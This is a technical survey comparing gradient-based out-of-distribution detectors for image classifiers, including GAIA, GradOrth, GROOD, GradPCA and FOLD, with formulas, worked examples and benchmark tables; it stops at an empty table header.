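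In a ReLU network, the derivative of a logit with respect to a unit's activation is zero when every path from the unit to the logit passes through an inactive ReLU. Suppose the later layers compute a logit of 2 ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 3) + ReLU(a₃). For activations (1, 1, 2), the first ReLU is inactive and the derivatives are 0, 0 and 1. For (2, 2, 2), the first ReLU is active and the derivatives are 2, 2 and 1. The number of zeros therefore depends on which later units are active.

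This number cannot be computed from the feature vector and predictions alone, but a forward pass also records which units are active. Counting those units might detect OOD images just as well. In their ablation studies, Chen and colleagues vary the norm, the layers and the way GAIA-A combines its two gradients, but do not include such a count.

The zeros also depend on the activation function. Smooth functions, common in transformers, rarely have a derivative of exactly zero, so GAIA-Z would have few zeros to count. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA does worse on vision transformers, but their explanation is that the way transformers encode position makes attribution difficult.

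### GAIA's results

The table gives average FPR95. The best other method is the strongest baseline in each row. ReAct caps unusually strong features before computing energy, and KNN measures the distance to nearby training features.

| ID data and network | Best other method | GradNorm | GAIA-A | GAIA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 26.36% (ASH) | 64.31% | 12.73% | 3.26% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 37.09% (ODIN) | 74.93% | 18.78% | 17.96% |
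| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 74.51% (ReAct) | 86.32% | 68.97% | 29.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 66.13% (KNN) | 85.89% | 36.29% | 38.63% |
| ImageNet-1K, BiT-S | 32.18% (ASH) | 54.70% | 37.42% | 52.92% |

On ImageNet, GAIA-A has an FPR95 of 37.42%, compared with 54.70% for GradNorm. The 17.28% reduction reported in the paper is the difference in percentage points, which is a relative reduction of about 32%.

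GAIA-Z's advantage varied widely between OOD sets. On ImageNet, its FPR95 on Textures was 11.32%, against 61.42% for GradNorm, but it did worse than GradNorm on the other three sets. With the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, its FPR95 on TinyImageNet was 87.06%, worse than the 76.94% of maximum softmax probability.

On ImageNet, GAIA-A's inner gradient alone had an FPR95 of 56.72% and its output gradient alone 67.02%, both worse than the two combined. The ImageNet results use only the last of the network's four blocks. Using all four raised FPR95 to 42.38% for GAIA-A and 63.28% for GAIA-Z. Chen and colleagues compared the blocks on the same OOD sets, so the method is free of tuning only after the blocks have been chosen.

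A later comparison supported the CIFAR-10 result more than the ImageNet one. In *GROOD* (2025), El Araby, Sahoo and colleagues tested GAIA, without stating which version, on the benchmarks of Zhang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, GAIA's AUROC was far above GradNorm's, at 85.1% for near-OOD images and 92.1% for far-OOD images, but the near-OOD figure had a standard deviation of 10.2 points over three training runs. On ImageNet-1K, GAIA and GradNorm were almost equal on far-OOD images, at 90.2% and 90.25%, but GAIA was 6 points worse on near-OOD images.

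### GradOrth: the part of the gradient in a familiar subspace

GradOrth measures how much of the last-layer gradient lies in directions that are common among ID features. It has three steps:

1. The network processes a few training images, ten per class for ImageNet or five per class for CIFAR, and the detector collects their feature vectors.
2. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions of these vectors. The detector keeps enough directions to retain 97% of their total squared length.
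3. For a test image, the detector projects the last-layer gradient onto these directions and takes the L2 norm. A small norm is a sign of an OOD input.

The last-layer gradient is the outer product of the features and the class errors, and the projection changes only the features. If the columns of B are the directions kept, the score is

S(x) = ‖Bᵀh‖₂ × ‖p − t‖₂.

*GradOrth* shows that the gradient is the outer product of the features and the class errors. A forward pass gives both factors, so the method does not need backpropagation. The paper uses the outer product to justify projecting the gradient, but its main experiments do not test the projected features without the class errors.

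The paper's algorithm does not specify the target t. A uniform target fits the rule better than the predicted class, because the predicted class would give confident in-distribution images small scores.

Suppose the in-distribution images in the GradNorm worked example use only the first two features, so the detector keeps those two directions. The table uses a uniform target and adds a fifth image.

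| Image | Features | GradNorm | GradOrth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (2, 1, 0) | 3.40 | 1.55 |
| OOD, uncertain | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| OOD, confident, weak features | (0, 0, 1) | 1.13 | 0 |
| OOD, confident, strong features | (0, 0, 4) | 4.53 | 0 |
| OOD, confident, strong familiar features | (4, 2, 0) | 6.80 | 3.10 |

GradOrth flags the confident image with features (0, 0, 4), which GradNorm ranks as more familiar than the ID image. It still accepts the last image, because its features are familiar, though stronger than usual.

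The next table compares the two methods on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a DenseNet-101 for CIFAR. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for each OOD set. Two of them differ slightly from the averages printed for GradOrth. For example, the printed ImageNet average is 18.57% instead of 18.9%.

| ID | FPR95, GradNorm | FPR95, GradOrth |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 40.3% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8% | 12.0% |
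| CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 33.4% |

On ImageNet, GradOrth also did better than the best version of ASH, which had an FPR95 of 22.7%. Using all layers instead of only the last made GradOrth's average FPR95 slightly worse on all three datasets. Raising the number of CIFAR images per class from five to forty lowered FPR95 by less than half a percentage point, so the method needs little ID data. The decomposition has to run only once, before deployment.

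### Low-dimensional gradients from the whole network

Wu and colleagues instead kept gradient information from every layer. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and distances between such long vectors are hard to use because they tend to become similar. Wu and colleagues therefore compress each gradient to 200 numbers for most CIFAR-10 networks or 1,000 for ImageNet networks, in four steps:

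1. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the energy score with respect to all the parameters. This gradient is −Σₖ pₖ∇fₖ, so it needs no label.
2. The method subtracts the average training gradient and rescales each entry by its typical size.
3. It projects the result onto a subspace learned from training gradients. The subspace contains either their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, or the average gradient of each class.
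4. An existing detector, such as KNN, uses the projected gradient in place of features. Detectors based on outputs, such as softmax confidence and energy, first need a new linear classifier trained on the projected gradients.

Reducing a gradient to its norm can discard much of its information. For example, the last-layer entries of the energy gradient are −hⱼpₖ. Because the predicted probabilities pₖ sum to one, the L1 norm of these entries before rescaling is ‖h‖₁ whatever the prediction, although the full vector still contains the probabilities.

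On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the projection fitted ID gradients much better than OOD gradients. Wu and colleagues divided the length of the part lost in projection by the length of the original gradient. This ratio averaged 0.08 for CIFAR-10 test images and 0.87 for OOD images from SVHN.

They did not use the ratio itself as a score because they thought it would take too much computation for such long vectors. But the principal components are at right angles to each other, so the squared length of the lost part is the squared length of the gradient minus that of its projection. Since the method already computes both vectors, the ratio would need little extra computation.

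The method also requires a lot of computation. Finding 200 principal components for the ResNet-18 took 14 hours on four graphics cards, while averaging the gradients by class took about 20 seconds. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, computing the class averages from 50,000 labelled training images took 45 minutes. Checking one test image then took about 0.7 seconds, almost all of it for backpropagation.

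With KNN as the detector on CIFAR-10, the subspace built from the ten class averages takes less compute but did worse than ordinary features. Its FPR95 was 39.14%, compared with 27.59% for ordinary features and 21.55% for the 200 principal components.

### Whether these gradients do better than features

Last-layer features and predictions do not determine the gradient of the whole network, as the earlier example with activations (3, 0) and (0, 1) showed. Wu and colleagues tested whether this matters for detection by giving the same detectors either last-layer features or projected gradients. The table shows the best average result on ImageNet with features and with gradients.

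| Network | FPR95, features | FPR95, gradients | AUROC, features | AUROC, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.70% | 23.03% | 93.30% | 95.45% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.11% | 43.16% | 88.81% | 90.33% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.47% | 37.96% | 90.32% | 91.39% |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.17% | 23.75% | 93.23% | 95.68% |

The gradients did better than features on all four networks, including a vision transformer, but the ResNet-50 advantage depends on a single OOD set, Places. With ReAct as the detector, FPR95 on Places was 0.00% with gradients and 33.48% with features. On the other three sets, it averaged 30.7% with gradients and 29.8% with features.

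Wu and colleagues attribute the perfect result to a large difference between ImageNet and Places in gradient space, which they illustrate with one image from each dataset. But no other network separated the two datasets nearly as well, and gradients from the same ResNet-50 gave an FPR95 of 45.34% on SUN, which also contains scenes. The perfect result may therefore be an artefact.

The results on the other three networks still favor the gradients, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the backward pass, because the gradients draw on every layer and the features come only from the last. The gradient versions of softmax confidence, energy and ReAct also use a newly trained classifier. A fairer control would use activations from several layers and a newly trained classifier.

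The gain was smaller on near-OOD images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD, KNN had an AUROC of 91.54% with gradients and 90.45% with features. Wu and colleagues also compared their method with GradNorm, ODIN and ViM (which combines features and energy). It performed about as well as these methods on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC on ImageNet was 5.24 points higher than that of the best of them.

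### GROOD: a gradient with respect to an artificial point

GROOD does not differentiate with respect to pixels, activations or weights. It adds an artificial "OOD prototype" to the feature space and measures how a test image would move it:

1. The detector averages the training features of each class to get one prototype per class.
2. It creates artificial OOD features by mixing each training image's early activations equally with the average early activations of its second most likely class. The remaining layers process the mixtures, and the average of the resulting features is the OOD prototype, q.
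3. For a test image, the detector measures the distance from h to every prototype and applies softmax to the negative distances. This gives a probability p_ood for the OOD prototype.
4. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to q, with any known class as the target.
5. The score is the distance from this gradient to the nearest gradient of a training image. A large distance is a sign of an OOD input.

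The gradient has a simple formula:

g(h) = p_ood(h) × (h − q) / ‖h − q‖₂.

This gradient is the same whichever known class is the target, so it can be computed without the image's label. Its L2 norm is p_ood, and its direction runs from the OOD prototype to the image's features.

The formula contains only the feature vector and stored prototypes, so GROOD does not need the classifier's predictions or, as El Araby and colleagues note, a backward pass. In effect, GROOD transforms the features and then searches for the nearest neighbour.

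Suppose the two class prototypes are at (0, 0) and (6, 0), and the OOD prototype is at (3, 4). A training image with features (0, 1) has a p_ood of 0.04. An OOD image at (3, 2) has a p_ood of 0.71, and its gradient is 0.69 away from the training image's gradient. But an image at (0, −20), far from every prototype, has a p_ood of 0.01. Its gradient is 0.03 away from the training image's, so GROOD would treat it as familiar. A score based only on distance to the nearest class prototype would easily flag it.

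El Araby and colleagues did test simpler scores on CIFAR-10.

| Score | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the OOD prototype | 79.9% | 84.3% |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 89.35% | 92.4% |
| Full GROOD score | 91.16% | 93.8% |

The paper concludes that the gradient captures more information than the distance. This is true of the distance to a single prototype, but the gradient cannot contain any information that is absent from the features h, so a nearest-neighbour search on those features is a better comparison. The next table gives the paper's near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROCs.

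| ID | KNN on features | GROOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.64% / 92.96% | 91.16% / 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.18% / 82.40% | 78.9% / 84.44% |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.57% / 93.16% | 83.4% / 92.19% |
| ImageNet-1K | 71.10% / 90.18% | 78.91% / 94.8% |

GROOD did better in six of the eight comparisons, but by a wide margin only on ImageNet-1K. It did better than GradNorm in all eight. The paper describes GROOD's far-OOD result on CIFAR-100 as the best among post-hoc methods, but its table lists a higher result for GAIA, 86.2%.

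GROOD also worked on transformers, where GradNorm failed. On ViT-B/16, GROOD's near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs were 76.47% and 90.84%, while GradNorm's were 39.28% and 41.75%. On Swin-T, GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC was 35.47%, although Hassan and colleagues had reported 82.24% for GradNorm on the related Swin-B. KNN, which uses features and no gradients, reached 74.11% and 90.60% on ViT-B/16, so most of GROOD's advantage over GradNorm on that model doesn't require a gradient.

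GROOD's performance depends heavily on where the OOD prototype lies. Its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose from 78.91% to 91.0% when El Araby and colleagues built the prototype from 100 images of the actual OOD set, which a real detector would not have. When they used the average of the class prototypes instead, which needs no artificial data, the AUROC fell to 71.25%, about the same as KNN's.

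## 2024 to 2026: testing whether unfamiliar inputs produce irregular gradients

Most gradient-based detectors share a premise, the irregular-gradient assumption: OOD inputs make a trained network's gradients abnormal. The methods differ in what they expect to be abnormal:

- Size: Lee and AlRegib expected larger gradients on OOD inputs, while Huang and colleagues expected smaller ones with a uniform target.
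- Direction: gradients on ID inputs keep to a few directions, while gradients on OOD inputs point elsewhere or conflict with one another.
- Pattern: the values within a gradient have an unusual arrangement, such as the missing zeros that GAIA looks for.
- Curvature: the loss bends more sharply around the network's weights on OOD inputs, so the gradient changes faster as the weights move.

No version of the assumption can hold for every kind of OOD input. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) prove in *GradPCA* that every detector does no better than guessing on some OOD distribution, such as one made up entirely of inputs the detector accepts. The assumption is therefore a claim about particular networks and the OOD inputs they are likely to receive.

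### Regularity and abnormality

Seleznova and colleagues divide detectors into two groups. Regularity-based detectors model where ID data lie in some space and flag anything outside that region. The Mahalanobis score and KNN do this with features, and GradOrth, GROOD and the low-dimensional gradients of Wu and colleagues do it with gradients. Abnormality-based detectors rely on OOD inputs disturbing the network, for example by lowering its confidence or producing odd activations, and have no model of the ID data.

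The abnormality-based group includes softmax confidence, energy, ODIN, GAIA and gradient-norm methods such as GradNorm and the detector by Lee and AlRegib. The gradient-based methods in this group depend directly on the assumption that OOD inputs produce irregular gradients. A regularity-based detector assumes only that OOD gradients fall outside the ID region.

### How GradPCA works

GradPCA models the ID region by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the network's gradients. Ordinary PCA would take too much computation with millions of parameters and many training images. Seleznova and colleagues avoid this by using a result from neural tangent kernel theory.

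The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs x and x′ is the inner product of their gradients, ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩, where f is an output of the network. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. During training, the kernel of a successful classifier tends to become large for two images of the same class and small for two images of different classes. Researchers call this NTK alignment.

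With perfect alignment, all the training images in a class have the same gradient. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would then produce only ten distinct gradients, which span at most ten dimensions. Real networks deviate from this, but the class averages can still capture most of the variation. GradPCA uses them in four steps:

1. It averages the gradients of the training images in each class and subtracts the overall average from each class average.
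2. It finds the principal directions of these C vectors and keeps enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. This requires only a C × C matrix of inner products.
3. For a test input, it computes the gradient, subtracts the overall average to get g, and projects g onto the principal directions.
4. The score is the projected length divided by the full length, ‖Pg‖₂/‖g‖₂, where P is the projection. A low score is a sign of an OOD input.

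Suppose the gradients have three entries and the class averages differ only in the first two. After centring, an ID gradient of (4, 2, 1) has length 4.58 and projected length 4.47, so its score is 0.98. A gradient of (3, 0, 4) scores 3/5, or 0.6. Multiplying either vector by ten leaves its score unchanged, so the GradPCA score does not depend on gradient size, which is what GradNorm measures.

Wu and colleagues had already measured the complement of this ratio, the projection loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, their average losses for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 correspond to scores of about 0.997 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for SVHN images.

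GradPCA can miss OOD inputs whose gradients stay within the ID directions. In the example, (40, −40, 0) scores a perfect 1, even if no ID gradient is near it. This is consistent with the paper's proof that an input is OOD if part of its representation lies outside the space that ID data span, provided the representation is continuous at that input. An input whose representation lies inside that space could be either ID or OOD.

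The guarantee for estimated directions is weaker. If the true covariance matrix has rank C and smallest nonzero eigenvalue λ, and the estimate is off by at most ε, an input is certainly OOD when its squared score is below

1 − 2ε/(λ − ε).

With λ = 10 and ε = 1, the limit is 0.78. Once ε reaches a third of λ, the limit is 0 and the theorem no longer identifies any input as OOD.

### What the default version computes

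PCA needs one gradient per image, but a classifier has C logits. In the main experiments, Seleznova and colleagues averaged the logits and used only the parameters of the classifier layer. For a single linear layer, the derivative of the average logit is

∂/∂Wⱼₖ [(1/C) Σᵢ fᵢ] = hⱼ/C.

This is the same for every class k, so the gradient is the feature vector h, copied C times and divided by C. The derivatives for the biases are constant and disappear when the average is subtracted. Copying and scaling do not affect the ratio of lengths, so running the same procedure on the features gives the default score. Computing the score this way requires neither backpropagation nor the predicted probabilities.

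The paper's general algorithm uses the largest logit instead of the average. The last-layer gradient of that logit contains h in the entries for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere, so a forward pass is still enough to compute it. The paper argues that OOD inputs are less likely to match in-distribution inputs in their gradients than in their features, because gradients have many more dimensions. This argument can apply only when GradPCA uses gradients from earlier layers, which is also an option.

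### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

Seleznova and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection than ImageNet-1k, with networks trained only on the ID dataset. For CIFAR-100, they compared a pretrained ResNetV2-50 with a ResNet-34, and for ImageNet, a pretrained ResNetV2-101 with a ResNetV2-50. The table gives average AUROCs. DICE removes less important weights before computing a score.

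| Detector | Group | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Abnormality | 82.1% | 82.1% | 61.7% | 71.5% |
| Energy | Abnormality | 85.5% | 84.3% | 67.6% | 83.9% |
| ReAct | Abnormality | 81.3% | 21.0% | 61.4% | 82.5% |
| DICE | Abnormality | 93.2% | 82.8% | 70.6% | 91.7% |
| GAIA-A | Abnormality | 81.3% | 85.8% | 47.4% | 87.9% |
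| GAIA-Z | Abnormality | 64.0% | 88.6% | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| Mahalanobis | Regularity | 90.7% | 83.7% | 74.7% | 43.6% |
| KNN | Regularity | 92.2% | 83.9% | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| GradOrth | Regularity | 92.9% | 85.5% | 66.1% | 90.3% |
| Low-dimensional gradients | Regularity | 87.9% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 78.0% |

On ImageNet, all six abnormality-based detectors did 4 to 40 points worse on the pretrained network. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities these detectors rely on. In one sentence, they recommend regularity-based methods for networks without pretraining, but this contradicts their tables and the rest of their discussion.

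The CIFAR-100 results fit the explanation less well. Both versions of GAIA did worse on the pretrained network, but softmax confidence and energy hardly changed, and DICE and ReAct improved. The regularity-based methods also had mixed results on ImageNet, where pretraining helped Mahalanobis and KNN but lowered GradOrth's AUROC by 24 points. The networks in each comparison also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

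On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, GradPCA's AUROC was 94.0%, below the 95.4% of a kernel PCA method that uses features. On ImageNet, GradPCA's AUROC was 90.2% without pretraining and 82.1% with it. Among the methods compared on the pretrained ImageNet network, 82.1% was the best AUROC, apart from a GradPCA variant that adds DICE. But GradPCA's FPR95 on that network was 66.2%, worse than the Mahalanobis score's 62.0% and the kernel PCA method's 56.1%.

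The experiment did not include GradNorm as a baseline, so it does not show how pretraining affects GradNorm. GradOrth is the most similar method in the table, since this implementation also used the gradient with a uniform target. Its large drop on ImageNet is a reason to test GradNorm on pretrained networks, but GradOrth's projection could have caused the drop.

### Do gradient directions conflict around unfamiliar inputs?

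Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) argue in *Gradient Short-Circuit* that the directions that raise the predicted class's logit are similar for neighbouring ID inputs but conflict for neighbouring OOD inputs.

Their main evidence is a plot of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images in the feature space of a ResNet-50's last block, reduced to two dimensions. The arrows marking local gradients are fairly uniform for CIFAR-10 but large and scattered for SVHN. The reduction to two dimensions can distort angles, and the main text gives no numerical measure of how well the directions agree.

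The method uses the gradient to remove features that may be responsible for false confidence:

1. The network computes the features and logits, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features.
2. The detector sets the 5% of features with the largest absolute gradients to zero.
3. It estimates the new logits by adding the effect of each removed feature to first order, which avoids a second forward pass.
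4. It computes log Σₖ exp(fₖ) from the new logits and flags the input as OOD if the result is low.

Suppose an OOD image has features (3, 1, 1, 1), an ID image has features (1, 3, 3, 3), and the weights for their predicted class are (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The OOD image has the higher logit, 7.5 against 6.5. Removing the first feature lowers the logits to 1.5 and 4.5, so the ID image now has the higher one. The method works if false confidence depends on a few influential features and correct confidence is spread over more of them. If an ID image relied as heavily on the first feature, its logit would fall as much.

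For the convolutional networks, Gu and colleagues change the features in the penultimate layer. If these are the inputs to the last linear layer, the predicted logit is f_c = Σⱼ Wⱼ꜀hⱼ + b_c and its derivative with respect to feature j is the weight Wⱼ꜀. All inputs with the same predicted class then have the same gradient, whether they are ID or OOD, and the method removes the same features from each of them. Gradients can conflict only between inputs with different predicted classes. Any difference between ID and OOD inputs comes from their feature values.

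In that case, the first-order estimate would also be exact, and a second pass through the remaining layer would take little computation. Yet the paper reports that the approximation cut running time from 3.78 to 1.98 times that of softmax confidence, so the implementation may have repeated more of the network than necessary.

The method performed well on CIFAR. With a DenseNet-101, its average FPR95 was 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and 23.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 13.9% and 28.3% for the next-best method and 26.6% and 68.5% for energy. In a separate test of ways to alter the features, the default setting had an FPR95 of 25.8% on CIFAR-100, which matches the main table's figure for the method combined with ASH, not the figure for the method alone.

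The ImageNet comparison is less reliable. The paper lists the same results on a MobileNetV2 as on a ResNet-50 for six baselines (softmax confidence, ODIN, energy, ReAct, Mahalanobis and KNN), to two decimal places on all four OOD sets. Two networks would not match this closely, so at least one set of baseline results was probably copied by mistake. On the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, the paper reports average FPR95s of 33.6% and 31.3%, about three points better than the only other method in the table.

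These results support removing influential features, but they do not test whether gradient directions conflict around OOD inputs. A direct test would measure the angles between the gradients of neighbouring inputs in a layer where the gradient can vary within a predicted class.

### Training a network to have small input gradients

Gradient size also depends on how a network was trained. *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, GReg, that trains networks to have small gradients on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. GReg detects OOD inputs by their energy score, and it trains the network so that this score changes slowly around each training image.

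Two inputs can have the same score but differ in how easily a small change would alter the detector's decision. Suppose the detector flags inputs with an energy above −6 as OOD, and two OOD images both have an energy of −4. If their input gradients have L2 norms of 0.5 and 5, moving each image a distance of 1 in the direction that lowers its energy fastest brings the first to about −4.5 and the second to about −9. The detector still flags the first but wrongly accepts the second.

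GReg adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss. An energy term pushes ID images below one energy threshold and OOD training images above another. A gradient term penalises the norm of ∇ₓS(x), where S is the energy. The gradient term applies only to images already on the correct side of their threshold, because flattening the score around a misclassified image would cause nearby images to be misclassified too.

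GReg's penalty acts on the same gradient as approximate mass, which treats a large gradient as a sign of OOD input. The penalty shrinks that gradient on OOD training images that the network already handles well. Sharifi and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that trains networks to widen the gap between ID and OOD gradient norms.

They also tracked the norm of the energy score's input gradient during training. Without the penalty, the norm rose rapidly as the energy loss fell. The penalty slowed this rise, and the energy loss still fell by a similar amount. A network can therefore learn to separate the energies of its ID and OOD training images without developing such large gradients.

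The method needs an auxiliary dataset of outliers and training or fine-tuning, so it is not post-hoc. When this dataset is large, the full version, GReg+, clusters the images by their normalised features. It then takes low-energy images from each cluster for the energy term, because the network has not yet learned to reject them, and high-energy images for the gradient term.

Sharifi and colleagues report a 4% improvement in FPR95 over the best earlier method in their ImageNet experiment. This comparison does not separate the effect of the gradient penalty from that of the sampling method.

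GReg relies on the assumption that ID and OOD data are far enough apart for an image's neighbours to belong to the same group. This assumption is less reliable for near-OOD inputs, because if an OOD image lies very close to an ID image, a score that changes slowly will be similar for both.

### Measuring curvature

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Its largest eigenvalue measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the total curvature over all directions. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured both in trained networks, using the same benchmarks and ResNet architectures as Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the largest eigenvalue.

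| Training data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet-200 | 549 | 942 | 1,148 |
| ImageNet-1K | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

For ImageNet-1K, moving the weights by 0.01 in the most curved direction adds, not counting the effect of the slope, about 0.035 to the average loss on ID images, 0.059 on near-OOD images and 0.099 on far-OOD images.

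The printed far-OOD average for ImageNet-200 leaves out iNaturalist, which had an eigenvalue of 2,586. Including it raises the average to 1,627 and strengthens the trend. The far-OOD averages also hide large differences between datasets. For CIFAR-10, the eigenvalue was 6,978 on SVHN but only 1,710 on Places, not much higher than the 1,398 on the near-OOD set TinyImageNet.

The trace was also larger on every OOD set than on ID data, but it did not always grow with distance from the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the trace was 10,578 on ID images, 24,214 on CIFAR-10, 26,680 on TinyImageNet and 25,003 on the far-OOD set Places.

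These figures describe the average loss over each dataset. Park and colleagues also plotted the trace for individual images. ID images had mostly low values, while OOD images had higher and more spread out values.

The description of these measurements refers only to the Hessian of "the loss", without naming the loss or the target, although both can affect the result. With cross-entropy, the Hessian for the weights is

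H = Jᵀ (∇²L) J + Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) ∇²fₖ,

where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, ∇²L is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits, and ∇²fₖ is the Hessian of logit k with respect to the weights. The first term is the same for every target, but the second contains tₖ. Using the predicted class instead of some other label could therefore change the measured curvature.

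### Why a confident OOD input has low curvature

The detector that Park and colleagues built from these observations, FOLD, avoids the missing label. It uses L = log Σₖ exp(fₖ), the energy with its sign reversed, as its loss. The first derivative with respect to logit k is the softmax probability pₖ. Differentiating again gives

∂²L/∂fₖ² = pₖ(1 − pₖ)  and  ∂²L/∂fₖ∂fⱼ = −pₖpⱼ for j ≠ k.

The trace adds the diagonal entries:

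tr(∇²L) = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ².

This is also ExGrad's output factor. Cross-entropy has the same logit Hessian for any fixed target, because the target only adds a term linear in the logits.

The trace depends only on the probabilities, so a confident OOD image has the same low curvature as a confident ID image. If the top probability is 0.99, the trace is always below 0.02. The curvature of the logits therefore cannot correct the overconfidence that makes softmax confidence fail.

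FOLD measures curvature with respect to the features, which also brings in the weights of the last layer. If wₖ is the weight vector for class k and w̄ = Σₖ pₖwₖ is their average under the prediction, the trace is

Σₖ pₖ ‖wₖ − w̄‖₂².

This is the spread of the class weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If a prediction is split evenly between two classes, the logit trace is 0.5 whichever classes they are, but the feature trace is 0.25 if their weight vectors are 1 apart and 4 if they are 4 apart. Confusion between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, can therefore produce a smaller feature trace than confusion between very different ones.

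If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, the feature trace is proportional to the logit trace, so both rank inputs in the same order. This may explain why the two performed almost equally on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 92.46% with features and 92.52% with logits. On ImageNet-200, it was 88.65% with features and 86.35% with logits. Both traces approach zero as the prediction becomes certain.

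Park and colleagues prove that expected curvature is higher on OOD data in a simplified problem with two Gaussian classes. The proof requires each class's average OOD feature vector to be no further from the decision boundary than its ID average, so it assumes that the shift does not increase typical confidence. This condition fails if the logit gap at the class centre is 1 for ID data and 3 for OOD data. The trace at the centre is then 0.39 for ID data and 0.09 for OOD data, so the OOD data have lower curvature there.

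### How FOLD uses the size of the features

To reduce the problem of confident predictions, FOLD divides the features by a power of their length before computing the curvature:

h̃ = h/‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1.

This divides the logits, apart from their bias terms, by ‖h‖^α, so each input gets its own temperature. Suppose an ID and an OOD image both have logits of 6, 0 and 0, with feature lengths of 2 and 4. Both logit traces are 0.01. With α = 1, the largest logits become 3 and 1.5 and the traces become 0.17 and 0.47, so the OOD image looks less familiar than the ID image. If the OOD image instead has a feature length of 1, its trace stays at 0.01 and it looks more familiar than the ID image.

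When the logits are equal, strong features therefore make an input score as less familiar in FOLD, but more familiar in GradNorm. The best value of α depends on the dataset. The table compares the average AUROCs of FOLD and softmax confidence, using the same normalisation for both.

| ID data | Score | No normalisation (α = 0) | Partial | Full (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 89.83% | 91.92% | 92.01% |
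| CIFAR-10 | FOLD | 89.72% | 92.42% | 92.46% |
| ImageNet-200 | Softmax confidence | 87.41% | 88.31% | 87.65% |
| ImageNet-200 | FOLD | 87.81% | 88.65% | 62.23% |

Removing the length of the features improved both scores on CIFAR-10. This fits GradNorm's near-chance result on the same benchmark, since GradNorm multiplies by that length. On ImageNet-200, full normalisation made FOLD much worse, so the feature length carries useful information there.

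Most of FOLD's improvement over softmax confidence comes from the normalisation, and curvature itself adds little in these tests. Without normalisation, the two methods' AUROCs differ by less than half a point on both datasets. With partial normalisation, FOLD's AUROC is 0.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points higher on ImageNet-200, but its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is one point worse.

The next table compares the full method with other detectors. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

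| ID data | Energy | KNN | ASH | FOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.00% / 48.24% | 92.19% / 27.52% | 77.42% / 81.61% | 92.46% / 29.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.15% / 56.26% | 81.66% / 56.17% | 79.79% / 61.37% | 81.94% / 51.62% |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.51% / 45.01% | 88.52% / 40.43% | 89.29% / 42.33% | 88.65% / 40.30% |
| ImageNet-1K | 84.03% / 50.46% | 82.55% / 48.83% | 88.71% / 37.02% | 85.74% / 48.35% |

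FOLD did well on all four datasets, while ASH was much better on ImageNet-1K and much worse on CIFAR-10. Adding ReAct raised FOLD's average AUROC from 87.20% to 87.91%, the best average in the paper. GradNorm was not among the paper's baselines either.

FOLD chooses α using a validation set of OOD images that share no classes with the test images. An automatic version, AutoFOLD, needs only labelled ID images. For each image, it removes the correct class's logit to imitate an unknown class, then picks the α that best separates the original predictions from the altered ones. AutoFOLD's average AUROC was 86.24%, almost the same as KNN's 86.23%, so FOLD's advantage over KNN depends on having OOD images for tuning.

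FOLD takes about as long as an ordinary forward pass, because its formula uses only the features, the predictions and the last layer's weights. Park and colleagues use the feature Hessian as a substitute for the Hessian of all the weights, which takes more computation, but the two do not always follow the same trend. For CIFAR-100, the average trace of the feature Hessian fell from 1.39 on near-OOD images to 1.26 on far-OOD images, while the average trace of the Hessian of all the weights rose slightly.

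### Which versions have direct support

A gradient score can reach a high AUROC because of the features or predictions it includes, so measuring the gradients themselves is a better test of the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce irregular gradients. The table lists the main measurements and the cases where each version of the assumption fails.

| Version | Measurement that supports it | Where it fails |
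|---|---|---|
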